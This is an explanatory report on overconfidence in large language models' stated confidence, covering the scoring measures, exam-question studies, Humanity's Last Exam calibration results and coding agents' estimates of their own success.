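# Overconfidence in large language models and their trouble following instructions for reporting confidence

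## What a confidence report is and how it is scored

A large language model is overconfident when the confidence it reports is higher than the share of its answers that are correct. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If a user asks how likely an answer is to be correct, the model will usually give a number. A user who knows that answers marked "90%" are right nine times in ten can decide which answers to check, and software can pass the doubtful ones to a person. Experiments since 2023 have mostly found the numbers too high. The reports can also get worse as the instructions for giving them become more demanding. The model may leave out the number or the answer, or fail to follow a rule that depends on the number.

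During pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue a document but has no particular tendency to follow instructions in it. In post-training, developers typically train the model on instructions paired with good replies, then have people compare replies and use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A post-trained model usually gives a probability when plainly asked for one, but post-training is also a suspected cause of overconfidence.

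### Where a confidence value comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence value from a model is to ask for it. Stated confidence is the probability of being correct that a model writes in its reply. Papers call it verbalized or verbal confidence. In an example from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), OpenAI's GPT-3 subtracts 55 from 952, answers 897 and gives a confidence of 61%. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses several forms of request: for the answer and probability in one reply, for the probability in a separate message afterwards, and for up to four guesses with a probability each. All of these requests work on any model that returns text.

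Token probability comes from the model's output distribution and does not depend on what the model claims. Anyone with access to the probabilities of the answer's tokens can combine them into one value. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long:

token probability = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

A two-token answer with token probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This score reflects how likely the wording is, but the user wants to know how likely the claim is to be true. A correct answer may score low because the model divides its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions of the same answer. A false claim can also score high if each word follows naturally from the last. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give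 the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem of wording by showing the model its own proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false, and reading the probability of the option "True", which they call P(True).

Agreement among repeated samples needs only text, like stated confidence. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. Xiong and colleagues draw M further answers and count how many match the original:

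agreement = (number of samples that match the original answer) / M

If seven of ten sampled answers match, the confidence is 0.7. Counting matches in free text requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, one of the methods that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. Sampling multiplies the computation needed for every question, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will show perfect agreement.

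### The scores, with ten answers as an example

Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence in each answer and gets six right. Let pᵢ be the stated confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is calibrated if its accuracy matches its stated confidence at every level, so that Pr(y = 1 | p) = p. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The model above is not calibrated, because only 60% of its 90%-confidence answers are right. The standard measures describe this mismatch differently.

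**Overconfidence** is average confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Here overconfidence is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The measure averages over all questions, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that overstates its accuracy by 20 points on hard questions and understates it by 20 points on equally many easy ones has an overconfidence of zero.

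**Expected calibration error (ECE)** prevents that kind of cancellation between groups. It sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin k, and weights each gap by the number of answers nₖ in the bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

All ten answers fall into one bin, so ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. Papers define the bins differently, so their ECE values are only roughly comparable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each.

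**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Six right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and four wrong ones 0.81 each, which gives 3.30/10 = 0.33. The formula rewards honest reporting. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected penalty for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

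and this is smallest when p = q. The remainder, q(1 − q), is uncertainty that no choice of number can remove, which is why a perfectly calibrated model can still have a Brier score well above zero.

**AUROC**, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, that is, how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Take one right and one wrong answer at random:

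AUROC = Pr(the right one has higher confidence) + ½ Pr(the two are equal)

Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. In the example every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

If the model instead reports 60% confidence for all ten answers, overconfidence and ECE drop to zero and the Brier score drops to 0.24, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because every answer still has the same confidence. If the model gives 80% to five answers, of which four are right, and 40% to the other five, of which two are right, ECE is again zero. Of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has higher confidence in 12, the two tie in 10, and the wrong one has higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71.

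| Report on the same ten answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The difference matters to a user who has time to check only five answers. If every answer is marked 60%, the user has to pick blindly and will catch two of the four errors on average. With the split report, the user checks the five answers marked 40% and catches three. A well-calibrated report can still be useless. Tian and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and states 50% each time, which has a perfect ECE.

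Something close to this happened with GPT-4 in 2023. Xiong and colleagues had it reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and it got 93.6% right while stating 100% confidence for every answer. The ECE was only 0.064, even though the reports gave no information about which answers were wrong. This report uses "saturation" to mean giving nearly the same very high value for almost every answer. Newer models still show considerable saturation. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 for 68.4% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 put 85.3% of its reports on just three values, yet reached an AUROC of 0.88, so a coarse report can still rank answers well. ECE becomes unstable when reports cluster like this, because most bins are empty and a small change in bin boundaries can move many answers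 into a different bin.

### Early results, 2022 and 2023

The first experiments, now mainly of historical interest, were fairly encouraging. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic, using its measured accuracy on each type of problem as the target. On unfamiliar questions with several correct answers, its stated confidence had a better Brier score than token probability (0.220 against 0.374), but on multiplication and division it had a worse one (0.155 against 0.104). Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the token probabilities of large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the options were labeled with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. A model after RLHF also looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers flattened its probabilities with a single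 adjustment.

Two papers from 2023 reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Tian and colleagues found that in models after RLHF, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token probabilities, often with half the ECE. Xiong and colleagues found stated confidence highly overconfident, with an average ECE of 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. The stated values were mostly between 80% and 100% and in multiples of five. This is partly compatible with Tian and colleagues' result, because stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities and still be poorly calibrated. When GPT-3.5 gave a single guess in their tests, using stated confidence instead of token probabilities reduced ECE from 0.140 to 0.068 on trivia, but only from 0.451 to 0.389 on questions that invite common misconceptions. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall, whereas Xiong and colleagues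 included arithmetic, law and ethics. Many of the commercial models did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples per question. Their comparison is therefore partly between stated confidence and agreement among samples. Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, found agreement among five samples a better signal than stated confidence.

Kim and Kang have since shown that comparisons between token probability and stated confidence depend heavily on the prompt, so they mean little unless the exact prompt is given. They took five open models and four sets of questions, kept every answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when reading its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to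 0.757, passing the 0.702 of stated confidence. The better-calibrated signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The main tests used fairly small models, but the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

### What makes a reporting instruction complex

A request for confidence can be as simple as "How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?", but researchers and software developers usually need more. For one set of science questions, Michael and colleagues asked for reasoning of at most 100 words, a single-letter answer, and a probability for each of four options, summing to 1. The whole reply had to be in JSON, a text format that programs can read. A reply can get the science right and still fail to meet these requirements.

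Failures of this kind can leave a reply with no confidence value to score. The parse rate is the share of replies from which a value can be extracted. It should be reported with any calibration figure, because ECE and AUROC are calculated only from those replies. The lowest parse rate in Kim and Kang's experiment was 89.8%, for a model whose long answers often hit the length limit before it gave a probability.

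Models also have more trouble with an unfamiliar scale. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence on a scale of 3 to 38 instead of 0 to 100, GPT-5.2 went clearly outside the range in 8.6% of replies and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 18.3%, and confidence separated right from wrong answers less well in all six models. An instruction can also include a rule for using the number, such as answering only above a stated confidence and otherwise saying "I don't know" (which researchers call abstention), so the model has to both produce a sensible number and act on it.

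The more requirements a request has, the less likely a model is to meet them all, even when each is easy. If a model meets each of six requirements 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all six only 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 requirements per request and found that failures were nearly independent. With eight requirements, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. (Multiplying the average gives 0.41⁸, which is below 0.1%. The observed figure is presumably higher because it averages over models of very different strength.) The strongest model, GPT-5.5, had less than a 50% chance of meeting every requirement when there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Many of Vasileva's requirements,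 such as avoiding a letter throughout an essay, are harder than writing a probability in the right place, so the pattern applies to confidence reports better than the exact percentages do.

Other tests show the same trend. *ComplexIF* (2026) finds that leading models score near the maximum on instructions given in a single message but far below it when many requirements build up over a conversation, and that they miss format requirements more often than requirements about meaning. Model size matters a good deal. In *LIFT* (2026), GPT-5.5's performance declines only mildly as requirements accumulate, while the smaller GPT-5 nano's collapses. Instructions from real use are harder still because they mix requirements for form and content with conditional rules. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test of such instructions in which the best model fully met fewer than 30% of them.

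A strict format can also make the answer less accurate. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports this loss in most of the open-weight models it covers (models whose parameters anyone can download), but almost no loss in recent closed models. Letting a model reason freely first and then format the result recovers most of the lost accuracy.

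## Exam questions: a study of eleven models, and Humanity's Last Exam

Exam questions have known answers, which makes them a convenient test of stated confidence. Michael and colleagues put six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing themselves in advance to a set of analyses so that they could not pick a striking one afterwards. On average the models stated 88% confidence in the answer they favored and were right 79% of the time, which is nine points of overconfidence. (The study's figures for the separate sets, weighted by number of questions, give averages nearer 81% and 72%, but the gap is again nine points.)

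Four of the sets are ordinary exam material. BoolQ consists of true-or-false questions of general knowledge and SciQ of multiple-choice science questions. SAT-EN takes reading passages from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and LSAT-AR takes logic puzzles from the law school entrance test. In HaluEval the model judges a ready-made answer, and half of the answers in the original set are deliberately false. LifeEval, which the researchers devised themselves, asks how long a person will live. Averaged over the eleven models, the results are:

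| Question set | Questions kept | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | 173 of 206 | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |
| SciQ | 995 of 1,000 | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| LifeEval | 751 of 808 | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 of 3,270 | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 of 2,000 | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |
| LSAT-AR | 86 of 230 | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and very overconfident on the logic puzzles. OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash got at least 95% of the puzzles right. The other seven models got between 29% and 45% right, yet stated between 64% and 90% confidence. GPT-4o, for example, got 36% right and stated 86% confidence. o3 was underconfident on the puzzles, with 97% accuracy and 82% confidence.

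HaluEval is only loosely comparable with the rest, because its prompt presented a ready-made answer as the model's own and asked for a probability without any reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average probability of 96%, though barely half were true, while o3 gave them 54%. HaluEval and BoolQ together supply about two thirds of the questions kept, so the nine-point average depends heavily on the choice of questions. With more reading passages and fewer planted errors, the same models would have looked well calibrated or even underconfident.

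### Replies that the study dropped

All of these figures come from replies that a program could read. The researchers dropped replies that were incomplete or broke the required format, a few that gave zero to every option, and 54 in which the model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". To compare all the models on the same questions, they then kept only the questions that every model had answered in usable form, so one unusable reply removed a question for all eleven. If each model failed on 8.5% of the questions, independently of the others, only 0.915¹¹ = 38% of the questions would remain, close to the 37% that remained in LSAT-AR.

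This probably makes the models look better on the logic puzzles than they were. Long, difficult problems are more likely to use up the permitted length before the answer appears, and the researchers had to raise o3's limit for sets such as LSAT-AR. If the lost questions were harder than average, the full set would show lower accuracy and, since confidence tends to fall less than accuracy, more overconfidence. Leaving out the hedged replies has the opposite effect, because the model admitted doubt in them, but 54 replies out of more than 80,000 can hardly change an average. The margin of error is also wide because few puzzles remain. For a model that gets 40% of 86 questions right, the 95% margin is about ten points in either direction.

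### LifeEval: the same task at different levels of difficulty

LifeEval varies the difficulty of its questions while keeping the task the same. Comparing different question sets cannot establish that difficulty causes overconfidence, because the sets also differ in subject, length and format. Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, depending on the question. In one example, the person is an American man who has lived at least 25 years, and the margin is five years. The study's sample reply is a guess of 78 with a stated probability of 35%.

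The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For each sex they list q(i), the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. For someone who has already reached age a, the chance of living to age i is

S(i) = (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a+1)) × … × (1 − q(i−1)).

The chance that a guess of k is right to within r years is the sum, over every age in that range, of the chance of reaching the age and then dying at it:

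P(k, r) = S(k−r) × q(k−r) + … + S(k+r) × q(k+r).

Suppose that half of the men alive at 25 reach 80, and that 6% of those who reach 80 die at that age. Then 3% of the original group die at 80. A guess of 80 with a margin of one year covers the ages 79, 80 and 81, so it is right about 9% of the time. With a margin of 20 years, the range covers 41 ages and includes most deaths.

Scoring guesses against a probability removes the luck of individual outcomes. The researchers had planned to score guesses as right or wrong, and they list the change among their deviations from the registered plan. The tables also give an exact measure of difficulty, which is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could reach. The best possible average score is 56.8%, and ten of the eleven models came within four points of it. The large differences between models were in the confidence they stated.

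With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. They were overconfident on the hard task and underconfident on the easy one, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. From the easy task to the hard one, the true probability fell by 82.4 points but stated confidence fell by only 46.3, or 0.56 points for each point of true probability. On a straight line through these two results, stated confidence equals the true probability at about 66%. A model that reports along this line will overstate its chances on harder questions and understate them on easier ones.

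Difficulty explains much of the variation in overconfidence between tests, and most of the exam sets fit this pattern. BoolQ does not fit it well, because the models got 82% of its questions right and were still overconfident by ten points. Something other than difficulty raises confidence on true-or-false questions like BoolQ's.

### The same effect in people

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect in people. Michael and colleagues consider a statistical explanation the simplest of those psychologists have proposed since. A harder question lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as the person notices the difficulty. Since people notice it imperfectly, their confidence varies less than their accuracy, and the gap between the two grows when questions are very hard or very easy. Other psychologists have explained overconfidence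 by motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself.

Language models also show the effect, which gives some support to the statistical explanation, since a model presumably has no self-esteem to protect. The support is limited because language models learn from human writing and may have picked up human habits of reporting confidence. Michael and colleagues attribute one shared habit, rounding to the nearest 5%, to imitation. They also doubt that the choice of hard questions accounts for all of the overconfidence. A person or a model can lack a relevant fact without knowing that it exists, and then has no reason to lower its confidence.

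The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether models are more or less overconfident than people on the same questions. It also cannot separate two kinds of overconfidence that psychologists distinguish. Overestimation means believing that one has done better than one has, and overprecision means being too certain that one knows the truth. A student who is sure she failed an exam that she passed shows overprecision without overestimation. The two coincide when the only question is how likely a single answer is to be right.

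### Reasoning and chat models on LifeEval

The hard-easy effect was much weaker in the five models that their developers market as reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, than in the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The researchers also measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. For a model that guesses well, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as it should when questions get harder, and a slope of 1 means that confidence does not change. The slope averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, stating around 80% confidence almost regardless of the margin.

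Chat models also rounded more often: 91.4% of their reports were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. Rounding alone does little harm, since it moves a number by at most 2.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 98.8% of its reports and still had an ECE of 0.063, less than half the chat models' average of 0.150.

Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. The life tables are public, and a model that remembers them can work out the right confidence without judging its own uncertainty. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. It found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of o3's, but in none of GPT-4o's or Claude Haiku 3's. The hard-easy effect remains without the replies that show any sign of the tables, but fewer than 50 replies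 are then left from each of those three reasoning models.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 offers a fairer comparison, because 692 of its 751 replies showed no sign of the tables. Its slope on those replies was 0.18, against 0.60 for GPT-4o when limited to the same kind of reply, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, the division into chat and reasoning models is rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model, although it solved nearly all the logic puzzles and had a LifeEval slope of 0.19. The two Claude Sonnet models count as reasoning models, although they solved fewer than half of the puzzles. The comparison is between finished products that differ in many ways, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

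### Humanity's Last Exam: a test built from questions that models failed

LifeEval's questions range from easy to hard. Humanity's Last Exam, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025, was built from questions that were hard for leading models at the time. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, on subjects from mathematics to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the selection process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening.

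Selecting questions this way makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On an exam made up of those 100 questions, it would have 90% confidence and no right answers. The early scores therefore exaggerate how overconfident the models used for the selection would be on hard questions chosen another way. Newer models were not used in the selection, so it should distort their scores less, though they may share some of the older models' mistakes.

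The exam asks for an explanation, a short answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Its calibration error is a root mean square (RMS). Like ECE, it compares accuracy with confidence in groups of answers, but it squares the gaps, so large ones count for more:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ/N) × (accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ)² )

For a model that always states the same confidence, this is simply the distance between that confidence and its accuracy.

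The models tested at launch had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy, 9.4% on the text-only questions, and Gemini Thinking had the highest calibration error, 93.9%.

### Lower confidence in o3

In April 2025 a few newer models had much smaller errors. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, looked for the reason and published the models' average stated confidence as well:

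| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

In every row, the calibration error is within three points of stated confidence minus accuracy, so nearly all of it is overconfidence. The improvement from o1 to o3 came mainly from lower stated confidence, which fell by 38 points while accuracy rose by 12.

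The lower numbers were not informative, however. o3 spread its confidence almost evenly from 0% to 100%, and its high-confidence answers were not visibly more accurate than its low-confidence ones. The last column of the table shows the error after replacing each model's reported confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. This would have greatly reduced the error for o1 but makes no significant difference for o3.

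Han and colleagues also tested the models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, to find out whether o3 was less confident about everything. o3 got 96.7% right and stated 84% confidence on average, while the other three models stated 99% or 100%. Michael and colleagues also found o3 underconfident on the SAT reading passages, where it stated 76% and was right 98% of the time. From the hard exam to the school problems, o3's accuracy rises by 76 points and its confidence by 29, while o1's accuracy rises by 88 points and its confidence by 7. Both models show the hard-easy effect, but o1's confidence hardly changes with difficulty.

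Han and colleagues could see no pattern in when o3 reported low confidence, so they added an instruction to explain the confidence score. o3 gave no explanations, but the instruction still changed the scores it reported. On GSM8K, scores between 0% and 50% disappeared, average confidence rose from 84% to 90%, and the calibration error fell from 24 to 9.

### How much of the later fall comes from accuracy

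Accuracy on the exam has risen since then. In August 2025, the top entry on Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50. In late 2026, the top entry has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39. Only two of the 33 entries had errors below 50 in August 2025, and eleven do now.

Calibration error can fall as accuracy rises, even if models report the same confidence as before. A model that always states 94% confidence would have a calibration error of 94 − 8 = 86 at 8% accuracy and about 39 at 54.8% accuracy, which matches the top entry. The next table applies the same subtraction to other models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are Scale's from May 2026, as reproduced in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

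| Entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 91 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 86 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 48 |
| Entry with the lowest error, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 48 |
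| Top entry, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 39 |

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 25 points and the error fell by 21. Higher accuracy accounts for the entire improvement, and the newer model's error is slightly higher than it would be if the model always stated 94% confidence. The top entry's error of 39 is also no lower than constant 94% confidence would give. This does not prove that the model always states 94%, because lower average confidence with more uneven gaps between confidence and accuracy could produce the same error. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have errors 11 to 19 points lower than constant 94% confidence would give, so they must state lower confidence at least some of the time. But from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, the error fell by only 12 points while accuracy rose by 19, so better reporting cannot explain that improvement.

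The entry with 46.5% accuracy has a calibration error of 20. This error cannot be much smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence can be no higher than about 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has practically the same accuracy but an error of 51. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ widely in how much confidence they state, so the difficulty of the questions alone does not explain overconfidence on this exam.

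The leaderboard does not report a measure of discrimination such as AUROC, so readers cannot tell whether the model with a calibration error of 20 gives lower confidence on its wrong answers or, like o3, gives low confidence almost at random. Some entries also omit the calibration error, including the recent Sonnet 5.5, which has 46.1% accuracy.

Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the calibration errors, because a confident right answer then counts as a confident wrong one. FutureHouse, a research organization, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. An earlier version of the Wikipedia article notes that the exam's makers partially replicated this finding. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam, so the mistakes would affect roughly 5% of all questions at most. That is far too few to explain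 a calibration error of 40 or 50, but the mistakes matter more as models improve. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a cleaned-up version that also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. A model that kept stating 94% confidence would score worse on the harder questions, so its calibration error could rise again without any change in its behavior.

The Center for AI Safety also uses the exam in its Risk Index, where a lower score means a safer model. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam among the index's six tests. If the index uses the leaderboard's calibration error, a model can lower its score by answering more questions correctly, even if it stays just as certain of its wrong answers.

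## Predictions: market questions and an agent's own coding tasks

When a model makes a prediction, it cannot recall the answer from training, as it might for an exam question, because the outcome is not yet known. Researchers have asked models to predict both world events and the success of their own work. In the second case, the models mostly worked as coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code in a loop.

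### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each task requires a change to an existing software project, on average 107 lines across four files, and automatic tests check whether the change works. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Claude on 27% and Gemini on 22%.

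A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read files but not run code or tests. Before the work began, it saw only the task description and the project. During the work, it saw what the coding agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, the proposed change to the code. In a variant of this review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

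| Model and success rate | Estimate made | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
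| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Every average in the table is far above the success rate. Before starting work, Gemini put its chance of success at 99% on average. After finishing, it gave its patches a 77% chance of being correct, but only 22% were. A company that accepted every patch given at least a 70% chance in the standard review would accept 72% of the failed patches.

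Always forecasting the model's overall success rate, whatever the task, would have scored better than the model's own estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, while the best of the three estimates in the table scored 0.31. The scores are 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude, and 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because nobody had told them how often they succeed. The tasks were also hard, which makes overconfidence likely (the hard-easy effect).

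On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both overconfident about their own patches and each other's. Both also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT-5.2-Codex by 23 points and Gemini by 19. Models sometimes favor their own output, but that does not explain these results.

### Why an early estimate may rank tasks better

For all three models, the estimate made before the work had a higher AUROC than the standard review, even though the reviewer had the same project and task description and could also see the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished patch makes the reviewer focus more on whether the code looks plausible and less on how difficult the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The early estimate was 45%, because the agent would need the exact name of an internal setting and had no outside reference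 for it. The reviewer gave 82% because the code's logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

The finding is tentative because the difference between the early and late estimates is not statistically significant for any of the models. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. All three comparisons favor the early estimate, but if there were no real difference, three independent comparisons would still do so one time in eight. The agreement is even weaker evidence here because the models worked on the same tasks, so the comparisons are not independent. It is safer to conclude that seeing the finished patch did not clearly help the models judge whether it worked.

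Estimates made during the work were no more useful for spotting failures. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. But the drop was similar on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so a rule that stopped an agent when its confidence fell would also stop many attempts that would have succeeded. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the decline cut ECE from 0.32 to 0.19, lower than in either kind of review, but AUROC stayed at 0.53. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

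### Asking the agent to look for bugs

Telling models to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and improved ECE for every model. In one task, the agent had to make a search on the book catalog OpenLibrary return an extra identifier, and its patch also failed. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still drop the identifier from the results, and gave it 25%.

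Lowering an overconfident model's estimates improves its calibration whether or not the reviewer has found real bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell on working and failing patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failing ones, so the search for bugs did not help distinguish them. A mathematical rescaling of the standard estimates, fitted to the known outcomes, reduced ECE to 0.01 without a search for bugs.

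The other two models' estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude. This suggests that the search found some real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

### Predicted scores and a stalled training job

An agent can also predict how good its result will be. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents scientific tasks such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. Each agent had to find a suitable specialist model among the files provided and write the code to run it. In some conditions it also had to state the score it expected. The researchers measured the error as

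(predicted score − actual score) / |specialist's score − score of the language model alone|.

On a task about DNA sequences, the specialist scored 0.746 and the language model alone scored −0.030, a difference of 0.776. If an agent expected to score 0.75 but scored 0.60, its error would be the 0.15 shortfall divided by that difference, or 0.19.

On average the agents overestimated their scores, and the smallest of the three main models overestimated the most. The errors shrank when the researchers gave the agents more information about the task, especially a full recipe. Asking the agents to verify their answers did not reduce the errors, probably because it hardly changed what they did. About three quarters of the runs checked only the format of the answer. The share that compared the answer with reference data rose from 19% with no request to 22% with the strictest request.

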